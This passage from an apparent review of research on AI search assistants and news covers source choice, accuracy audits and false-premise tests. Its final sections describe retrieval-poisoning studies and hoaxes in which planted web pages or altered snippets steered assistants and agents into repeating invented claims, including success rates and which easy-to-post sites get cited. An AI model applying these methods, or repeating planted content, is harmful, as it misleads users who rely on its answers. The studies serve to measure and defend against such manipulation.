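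In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) directly compared the news sources used by search engines and AI models. They selected 1,901 events in nine countries from April and May 2025 and had a language model write a question about each. They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They also varied the user's language and apparent location to compare, for example, the results for a Brazilian asking in Portuguese from Brazil with those for an American asking in English from the United States.

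To measure diversity, the researchers calculated how often two answers to different questions drew on the same outlet and converted this into an effective number of outlets. For questions in English about a single country, this number was lower for all four models than for the search engines. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French, it was again lower for GPT and Perplexity, but it was higher for Grok, and for Claude when the user was in the country concerned. The models' numbers changed little between languages, while Google's rose from 76.5 for local users to 124 for Americans asking in English, counting all nine countries together. Much of the gap in English is therefore due to search engines offering English speakers more outlets.

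The models returned a smaller share of domestic news outlets than search engines did. When local people asked in their own language, only 41.3% of the news outlets returned by search engines were from their own country. The models' shares were lower by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT) and 11.6 points (Perplexity). GPT's share was not significantly lower than that of Google alone, and in Peru and El Salvador it was higher. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher shares on every system, so a country with few news sites is at a disadvantage even without an assistant.

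Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small ones from 2024, and Kerche and colleagues reached all four through developer interfaces rather than the public apps. They could see only the pages GPT cited, but they counted every page the other three retrieved. The findings are stronger evidence that geography and language affect the choice of sources than of the size of that effect in today's products.

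A second paper on Copilot and Taiwan's 2024 election, by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai (2025), reports similar findings. According to Yang's summary, Copilot relied mainly on professional news outlets and strongly favoured English-language ones from Britain and the United States, whatever the language of the question. Deliberate disinformation was rare, but Copilot often misattributed or misreported the articles it cited.

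Where the government controls much of the press, asking in the country's own language can lead assistants to cite more state-controlled media. In the AI Search Arena data, Carragher found that 16.7% of citations to a country's own outlets went to state-controlled media when people asked in the national language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. For questions in the national language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. Russia and China account for most of the effect. Of the ten countries with enough data to test separately, seven had more state-media citations than traffic would predict and three had fewer, which is too small a difference to establish a general rule.

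### Do AI answers cite more credible sources?

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse and say their result contradicts the earlier one. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11,372, mostly from research collections | 55,393 trending searches |
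| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Places | Up to 243 countries | United States |
| Credibility rating | High or low, with "medium" counted as low | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Share of sources with a rating | 18.7% in overviews, 20.8% in ordinary results | 60.5% in overviews, 51.8% in ordinary results |
| Result | Overviews less credible | Overviews more credible, 0.732 against 0.645 |

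Aral and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news and other media. Four-fifths of the sites in their data had no rating, so the result describes only a minority of sources. They also counted "medium" sites as low, so an overview that replaces a highly rated newspaper with a middling one counts as the same change as one that replaces it with a conspiracy site. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, Wikipedia made up 32% of rated sources and scored just below the midpoint on the same website's ratings, so how a study classifies that one site can shift the overall result.

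The scores used by Xu and colleagues combine several sets of expert and crowd ratings and cover far more of the links. They are low for social platforms, with Facebook at 0.407 compared with 1.000 for Reuters. The share of links going to such platforms was nearly three times as high in ordinary results as in overviews, so some of the overviews' advantage probably comes from citing fewer of them. Avoiding unmoderated posts is an improvement, but it doesn't show that Google's overviews cite better newspapers.

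The studies' queries and dates may matter too. Plenty of recent news covers a trending search topic such as an Oscar winner or a basketball draw, whereas a question from an old research collection might lead to a hobby site. Google also changed its models and its selection of sources between the two studies.

Other comparisons don't consistently favour either AI assistants or conventional search engines. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the six AI products fell between Google and Bing for credibility, and Gemini scored lowest. Bing did best partly because it often linked to its own pages and to Cambridge University Press's site. Yang also cites a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), who ran more than 80,000 queries on 11 countries with elections. Their search tool, built from GPT-4o and a news database, returned more low-quality sources than Google News.

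Most news citations go to outlets with good ratings. Yang rated as high quality 96% of the scored news citations from OpenAI's models, 92% of those from Google's and 90% of those from Perplexity's. Yang did not compare them with ordinary search results, and the ratings apply to whole outlets rather than individual articles.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI Overviews cited better-rated sources than Google's first page for popular American searches in spring 2026, but it does not support a general claim that AI search uses more or less credible sources than ordinary search. Applying both sets of ratings to the same links would show how much of the conflict comes from the difference in ratings.

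### The political leaning of cited outlets

American and international audits generally find that AI assistants cite many more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans tended to share them on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning ones received 1.2% or less from each. Most citations went to outlets in a broad centre that included the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian. The imbalance remained after adjusting for the subject and type of question, so the questions people asked do not seem to explain it. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, the outlets' leaning and quality did not significantly affect which answer people preferred.

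Using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that the average source was left of centre on Google and Bing as well as on all six AI products. Aral and colleagues, using ratings from the same website, found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary results did. Both findings can hold because the sources in AI answers can lean left overall, but less so than those on Google's first page. Replacing ordinary search with overviews might therefore move readers slightly to the right, even though most of the sources cited would be left-leaning or centrist.

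The pattern may not hold outside large English-speaking countries. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers from an Icelandic AI service that searched the web. Of the 153 citations to outlets in a national media survey, 57% went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. Because Iceland has few national outlets, leaving out the largest can change the political balance of those cited.

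An outlet's political leaning also doesn't reliably indicate which politicians an answer will mention. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, asked neutral questions before the 2024 European Parliament elections and counted the parties and politicians in the results. All four search engines they tested, and ChatGPT without web access, mentioned the radical right most often. Copilot, which had web access, did not show this pattern, though the study collected only 128 answers from the two assistants for the European elections. A left-leaning newspaper can publish many stories about the radical right, so an assistant may cite mostly left-leaning outlets and still mention the radical right most often.

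### What happens when the outlet's name changes

Citation counts cannot show whether a preference for a source comes from the search step or from the model. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without the search step. The researchers took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that publishes articles from the left, centre and right on the same event. For each event, a model read all three articles and chose one. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped between articles.

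Outlet names had a large effect on which articles the models chose, even when the text was the same. Most of the larger models became more likely to choose an article from a right-leaning outlet when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. This could explain part of the leaning in citation studies, since a model that receives a balanced set of pages may still favour those with familiar names.

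Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and in some cases it increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Smaller models showed weaker preferences. In a separate test on 12 models, Khan and colleagues attached different outlets' names to pairs of stories with the same meaning and asked which met higher journalistic standards. Strong preferences appeared again, and the models that had them tended to rank the outlets similarly. How often an outlet appeared in training text does not explain the ranking. In ten common collections of that text, Fox News appeared often alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high.

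Source choice also depends on how an outlet's name is shown. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. A respected outlet can lose its advantage if the model does not recognise its label, and an impostor might gain an advantage by copying a familiar one.

These tests used small or medium-sized models that chose from articles supplied by the researchers, whereas a public assistant also uses a search engine and follows hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Some preference for known outlets is useful. An editor with two conflicting reports would normally trust Reuters over an unknown site, and for a breaking story the outlet's record may be the only evidence available. But the same preference works badly when a local newspaper has the original report and a famous one has a shortened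 copy, because the model may choose the copy.

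## How accurately the answers report the news

An assistant answering a question about a rail strike can go wrong in at least four ways. The search may return the wrong page, such as an article about last month's strike. The model may misread the right page and report a proposed pay rise as an agreed one. It may link to a page that does not support its statement. Or the reader may wrongly assume that the drivers walked out, rather than the signallers, and ask why, and the assistant may accept the mistake and explain the drivers' grievances.

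A better search index would help with the first of these problems but do little for a reader who starts from a false belief. Published error rates range from under 5% to almost half, partly because they include the four problems in different proportions.

### Questions about the same day's news

In the most detailed test, reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search switched on about fresh BBC stories. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: the English one for the United States and Canada, the French one for Africa, and those in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 25 questions a day for each service in the language of its articles, 2,100 in all. One Hindi question was about the time and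 place of a Lamborghini crash on a road in Kanpur. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were plausible, such as a slightly different number or a real remark credited to the wrong person.

Four models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, but this lead means little, since Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a comparable 2022 test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60%.

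People who ask a chatbot about the news do not give it five answers to choose from. To see how much the options helped, Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions in April both with and without them. Without them, accuracy across the six models fell from 86.9% to about 70%, though the models' ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o mini lost 22 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. Subtracting those losses from the February scores would put Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the low 80s.

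BBC stories are easy to find on the web, and other outlets often carry the same facts, so a local newspaper's exclusive would probably be a harder test. But the BBC also tries to block AI companies' crawlers, which makes the test harder, and GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude almost never cited it. These models could still score points, because an answer counted as correct wherever the model had found the fact.

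### Most errors began with the search

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and took the majority view. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Together these make up 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page, and 8.2% came from the chatbot overriding what it had read with its own reasoning. In a further 9.2%, the chatbot had the right information but gave its answer in a form the scoring software couldn't use.

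The sorting of errors is approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of them. A search can also fail because of the model rather than the search engine, since the model writes the search terms and picks from the results. Still, a few mislabelled cases wouldn't close the gap between 71.5% and 3.3%.

Errors from related pages are the hardest to judge. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports put the figure at 10–12%. A model that answered 10–12% had reported its source accurately, and this might have been a good answer for a reader with a general interest in Indian sailors, but the test marked it wrong because the question came from the BBC article. The BBC had also given the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure of 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles) pointed to a different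 option. Some of the measured error is therefore due to rounding or disagreement between sources.

### The gap in Hindi

Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Every model did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the models averaged about 84% in Hindi and 92% to 95% in the other languages. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two percentage points of English, so using a language other than English does not generally lower accuracy much.

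The models wrote fluent Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues trace the problem mainly to search. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Turning on search also helped less in Hindi. GPT-5 gained 15 percentage points from it, compared with 31 in English.

Two features of the test may have widened the gap. BBC Hindi ran more stories about local events, transport and education. The models did poorly on these topics in every language, although Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would for someone in Delhi.

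Chinese-language news shows a different problem, in which the search finds pages in the reader's language but the pages are unreliable. In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found chatbots citing Chinese and Russian state media, as well as fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. When asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet for the false claim that more than a third of the population had.

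### What changes when search is off

Suzgun and colleagues also asked the same models the English questions with search disabled. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from less than one to twelve a day, out of 25 questions.

Without search, the models averaged roughly 57%, which may seem high for events that happened after training ended. The multiple-choice format explains part of this. Random guessing would get 20% right, and a model that could answer 46% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would get 57%. Many questions also concerned new developments in long-running stories, where a well-informed guess can succeed.

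In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked eight models an open question, with no answer options, about each of 2,267 prominent Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026. They tested a cheap model and a more capable one from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all with search off. For stories from before a model's training ended, about three-quarters of the answers showed at least partial knowledge. For later stories, only 11% of the cheap models' answers and 7% of the more capable models' answers were accurate.

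The capable models scored lower partly because they guessed less. OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-5-mini, gave a substantive answer for 72% of the stories it could not have had information about, and 69% of those answers were wrong. For example, it answered that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, when the bank had cut them, and that flash floods had caused Calgary's water crisis that month, when the cause was a burst water main. Anthropic's cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for only 7% of such stories and mostly replied that it did not know for the rest.

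The accuracy ratings in this audit are rough, because the two language models that separately rated the answers agreed only moderately on accuracy, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The steep fall at the end of training would probably still appear under a stricter rating, but the difference between 11% and 7% might not.

Search thus changes the kind of error that assistants make. A standalone model that lacks the news can only produce a disclaimer or a made-up answer. A search-integrated assistant usually has some source material, and its errors often come from a real page about a similar event or an earlier stage of the same one. These errors are harder to spot because a reader who opens the link will find the same figure there.

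Bridgman and Owen also tested the cheap models with search turned on, using questions based on 140 articles. Of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting, 51% differed from it in some way. An answer that accurately followed another newspaper's account would also count as different, so the 51% is not an error rate.

### Questions with a mistake in them

Most tests use questions that are factually accurate. Suzgun and colleagues instead introduced one false detail into each English question from four days of their study. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave the figure as 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The models could choose 53%, one of four other figures, or "Insufficient information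 to answer", which was the correct choice.

| Model | Ordinary questions right, all languages | False-premise questions right | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

Noticing a false premise did not always lead to a correct answer. Claude noticed 78% of the false premises but often picked one of the figures anyway. In a conversation, such an answer could be more useful than its score suggests, as long as the warning appears in the visible text. Grok noticed fewer false premises but abstained more often. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, so it would usually have confirmed the mistake of a reader who had mixed up two organisations.

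These results come from 100 questions per model, written to mislead, and a list of options invites a choice in a way that ordinary conversation does not. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a later experiment with NewsGuard, published in August. Popular chatbots mostly disputed false stories spread by foreign states. AI summaries in search results did worse, but still disputed the stories in a majority of cases. The models were probably newer, but the task was also different. A search may find a published fact-check of a propaganda story that has circulated for months, but nobody has written an article to correct one reader's mistake about a think tank.

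An assistant can also wrongly deny that a real event happened. In 2025, a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that they had not been stuck and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

### Claims that the cited pages do not support

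A link is supposed to let the reader check a statement. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a related test in March 2025. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. The test shows that the tools of that time were poor at identifying articles, but it did not measure how often they misreported the news.

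Xu and colleagues checked AI Overviews from March and April 2026 more directly. A language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate factual claims and compared each with the text of the pages that the overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, though for 4.4% of the total the support was only general. The other 11.0% were unsupported:

- No cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%). One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of its sources named.
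- A cited page contradicted the claim (2.7%). One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another (1.4%), for instance over the release year of a film.

The figure is 9.6% if conflicts between sources don't count against the overview. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, Coachella tickets may well have been on sale at AXS.

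Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. Pages that the software could not read properly create more uncertainty. It skipped social media and video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would look unsupported. If these sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate of such claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather questions also inflated the total, because the forecast had often changed by the time the software read the page.

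In other respects the check was lenient. A claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page or the supporting page was itself wrong. The credibility of an overview's sources had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that they supported. Political claims were supported slightly more often than average (93.7%), but they came from only 162 overviews.

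### From single claims to whole answers

An error rate of 11% per claim implies a much higher rate per answer. If each claim has a 0.89 chance of being supported, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all ten claims in an answer are supported is 0.89 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.89¹⁰ = 1 − 0.31 = 0.69

So 69% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. At the lower rate of 5.3%, the figure would be 42%.

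But the claims in an answer often come from the same few pages, so one bad retrieval can leave several of them unsupported. Suppose the search goes wrong for one answer in ten, and half the claims in those answers are unsupported. For the overall rate of unsupported claims to stay at 11%, the rate in the other answers must be about 6.7%. Then 55% of ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 69% if claims were independent, although the total number of unsupported claims is the same.

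The overviews show signs of this clustering, as 41.9% of them had no unsupported claims. They averaged about 13 claims each, and if errors were independent, only 22% of 13-claim answers would have no unsupported claims. Part of the gap arises because the overviews varied in length, and short ones have fewer chances to go wrong. But 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 had support for none. Ten or more independent errors in a single answer would be very rare at an error rate of 11%.

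Because unsupported claims cluster in certain answers, more answers are free of them than the simple calculation would give, and finding one in an answer is a reason for readers to distrust the rest of it.

### What journalists found

Checks of single facts miss much of what an editor would object to. The largest assessment by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 whole answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and views wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

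They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the answers that included direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. Perplexity, for example, made up two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and reworded a third.

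Gemini raised the totals, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the difference was in sourcing. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" and then linked to another site or to nothing. The broadcasters may have encouraged this by beginning each question with a request to use their material where possible. Accuracy varied less, with significant problems in between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers.

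Many of the factual errors came from outdated information rather than invented information. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Assistants had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

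Other answers misled without stating anything false. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that, of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. Its source had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 of them closely, and found an effect in 25 of those 29. The answer made the effect look rare, although the source had found it in nearly every event it studied closely.

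Journalists found significant problems in between 26% and 67% of answers, depending on which broadcaster they worked for. The study was not designed to compare languages, and each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so the range may reflect differences in the journalists' standards as much as differences between the assistants' answers. The journalists were also judging products that use their employers' work, while the EBU and the BBC were calling for tighter rules on AI companies. This could affect whether a journalist rated a problem as minor or significant, but it doesn't cast doubt on the plain factual errors, which anyone can check.

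### Why the error rates differ

| Study | What it counts | What it compares the answer with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | One requested fact | A BBC article | 4% to 31% wrong with options, depending on the model |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Each claim in an answer | The pages cited | 11.0% unsupported |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | A whole answer | Journalists' judgement | 45% with a significant problem |

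A question test checks one fact and ignores the rest of the answer. A chatbot that names the right city for the peace talks gets full marks even if the next sentence misquotes a minister. A claim check covers every sentence but measures agreement with the sources instead of truth, so an answer that repeats a newspaper's mistake passes. Much of VRT's climate answer would probably also have passed a claim check, since the numbers 219 and 25 were both in the source. Journalists can catch the misleading comparison, but they may disagree about how serious it is.

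The error rate depends as much on whether one counts claims or whole answers as on how the answers are checked. In the claim check, 58% of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim, which is higher than the 45% from the journalists. The claim check counted every lapse, however trivial, while the 45% includes only answers with a problem that a journalist considered significant.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was among the questions the assistants had most trouble with, and software could not mark any answer to it as right or wrong. In the claim check, more than a third of the overviews answered searches about sport. None of the studies weighted its questions by how often people ask them, so none shows what share of ordinary news answers are wrong.

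The EBU and BBC checked whether assistants were improving by repeating a test on the BBC's own questions. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is not exact because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relied on the 2025 results.

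NewsGuard's repeated test appears to show the opposite trend. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, as the chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate of false claims rose much less, from about 26% to 35%. The share of all questions answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

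## How published web pages can change the answers

Most of the errors described above were accidents, but people can also cause errors on purpose by publishing a page for an assistant to find. If the assistant searches the web, the page can affect its answers within a day, before a new model is trained. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues published articles in April about a concept they had invented, then asked ten AI search products about it every day. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, cited the articles the next day. ChatGPT's citations built up between the third and fifth days.

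Taking a page down affects the answers more slowly. The researchers deleted all their articles after eleven days, and Doubao was still citing them four days later. A false report may therefore keep appearing in AI answers for a while after a website withdraws it.

### Three conditions for misleading a reader

For a planted page to mislead someone, the search system has to retrieve it, the model has to use its claim, and the answer has to repeat the claim without a warning that it is doubtful. Suppose the chance of retrieval is 0.5. The model uses a retrieved page with a chance of 0.6, and it leaves out any warning with a chance of 0.8. The chance that all this happens is:

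0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

The page would mislead in about one answer in four. These numbers are illustrative, but multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps affect one another, because each probability applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

Competing pages lower all three probabilities. Suppose the planted page reports that a union has called off tomorrow's rail strike, while a dozen news sites report that the strike is going ahead. The news sites compete for the limited places in the retrieved set, which might cut the chance of retrieval to 0.2. If the planted page is retrieved, the model also has several pages that contradict it, so the chance of use might fall to 0.3. If the model still mentions the claim, it can add that other sources dispute it, which might lower the third probability to 0.4. The combined probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or about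 one answer in forty.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source deep-research agents, assistants that run many searches and write a long report from the results. They used 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. The researchers altered the search results on their way to the agent rather than posting anything online. They added about 13 words praising an invented business or product to the snippet of one page, such as a Reddit thread.

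One agent, STORM, received the altered text in 76.2% of its runs, and 48.6% of the reports from those runs named the invented business or product. That amounts to 37% of all its runs, compared with 31% and 22% for the other two agents. These figures count any mention by name, whether or not the report expressed doubt.

These rates are high partly because the researchers picked pages that the agents retrieved repeatedly. In a further test with 460 more varied questions about dietary supplements, only 21.5% of runs retrieved altered text. When the agent did retrieve it, it named the invented compound 46.5% of the time, about as often as STORM had named the invented businesses. The overall rate fell to 10% because the agent retrieved altered text less often.

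Running dozens of searches did not necessarily dilute the effect of one bad page, because different searches often returned the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A large amount of genuine text also gave little protection. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the planted passage made up at most 4% of the material they retrieved, yet between 30% and 53% of the reports that drew on those threads named the invented entity. Rival pages probably give less protection when a question asks for a list, such as good restaurants, than when it has a single answer, such as whether the trains will run, because a list can always include another entry.

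### Data voids and the hot dog champion

A data void is a query for which few or no reliable pages exist, so a poor page can dominate the results. If no other pages compete with it, all three probabilities can approach 1.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested such a case in February 2026. He wrote an article on his personal website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put himself first. The article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that does not exist, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The others in the ranking were a mix of invented people and real reporters who had agreed to appear.

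Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, although Gizmodo notes that it may only have been slower to pick up the page. Germain also made up a story about traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping. He described this hoax in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and the interviewer searched for it as they spoke. The AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their routines.

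The test shows that a single page on a little-visited site can supply an entire answer, and that several assistants lacked a check that would have stopped it. Google says it tries not to show overviews on subjects with few good pages, but it showed one here. Almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and only Germain had described the contest he asked about, so an assistant that searched for it had few other sources. The test does not show how easily someone could change an answer about a rail strike or an election, where the page would have to compete with hundreds of others.

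An attempt to repeat the trick failed because other pages now covered the topic. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her own name at the top of the hot dog rankings, but the assistant she tried still named Germain. He told Scientific American that by then more pages mentioned his claim, including his BBC article and several blog posts. He thinks the BBC article strengthened his position even though it explained that the claim was false.

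Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any journalist and said that no prominent ones were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of well-known technology reporters. When pressed for real information, it named Germain, described the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page and some of the coverage. Google and OpenAI may have changed their systems, but the coverage alone could explain much of the improvement, since an assistant searching for the subject would now find articles about a hoax. If so, a page about another invented contest would fool the assistants just as easily.

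Breaking news can create a short-lived data void. In the first minutes after a train derails, a false page about the cause may have no competition while many people are searching for information. The void closes as newspapers publish, but an assistant that has stored the false page may take longer to update its answers.

### Tests on deployed assistants

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test on public products, covering ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI search and six Chinese assistants. Besides the invented concept, they published articles about an invented product and about a technology debate that many other pages already covered. Each article contained made-up phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even if the answer didn't link to it.

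| Subject of the planted articles | Assistants that cited them within a week | Answers citing them, once an assistant had started | Answers repeating a planted detail, once an assistant had started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages exclude assistants that never cited the articles and, for the other assistants, the days before their first citation. Over the whole week and all ten products, 17.5% of the answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

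The results fit the idea that answers are harder to manipulate when there are competing pages. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so a question about it was a data void. The product was also invented, but it had to compete with real products when people asked what to buy. The researchers caution that competition may not be the only cause, because the subjects also invited different kinds of questions.

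The test also distinguishes citing the articles about the invented concept from repeating their planted details. Once it had started, Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail. Google cited them in 46% of its answers and repeated a detail in 6%, ChatGPT in 35% and 10%, and Doubao in 86% and 66%. Each percentage comes from 20 to 35 answers, so the ranking is rough, but counting citations alone would clearly have overstated the influence on Perplexity's users.

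In a second round, the researchers invented ten everyday subjects, including products, places and entertainment. Material about nine of them reached at least one assistant, and planted details appeared in 28.8% of all answers. The number of assistants that cited the articles ranged from none to eight, depending on the subject.

Where an article appeared mattered more than how many articles there were. For five obscure travel topics, the researchers put one article on a site that assistants often cite and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cite. The often-cited site got the first response in all five cases. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts to get a citation, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had produced none after a week. Germain's personal site did far better with one article, perhaps because his subject had no competition or because search engines had already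 indexed his site.

Most of the sites that assistants cite often are not hard to post on. On average, eight of the ten sites that each assistant cited most accept material from ordinary users. Broadcasters use YouTube too, so this doesn't mean that most of the citations are to amateur work. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, and 15 had only low or moderate barriers. Moderators check posts against their site's own rules, but nobody at the site checks whether a post is fit to be used as evidence in an answer that reaches millions of people.

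Publishing more articles about a subject brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A subject with one article received 24 citations, and a subject with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each quantity was tested with a different invented subject, so some of the difference may come from the subjects. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites covered in the next section, also publishes in bulk.

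Liu and colleagues avoided politics, health and public safety for ethical reasons, so they did not plant false news. The closest comparison to a heavily covered news story is the existing debate they tested, and answers about it rarely included the planted details.

Some services also filter material by popularity before it reaches the model. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, 10,000 questions, three times each. The feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, which would make it harder to get a new comment with no votes into an answer. Differences between the three answers to a question came mainly from retrieval. A planted comment might therefore appear in one person's answer but not another's, and a researcher who asked only once could easily miss it.

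### AI-generated pages as sources

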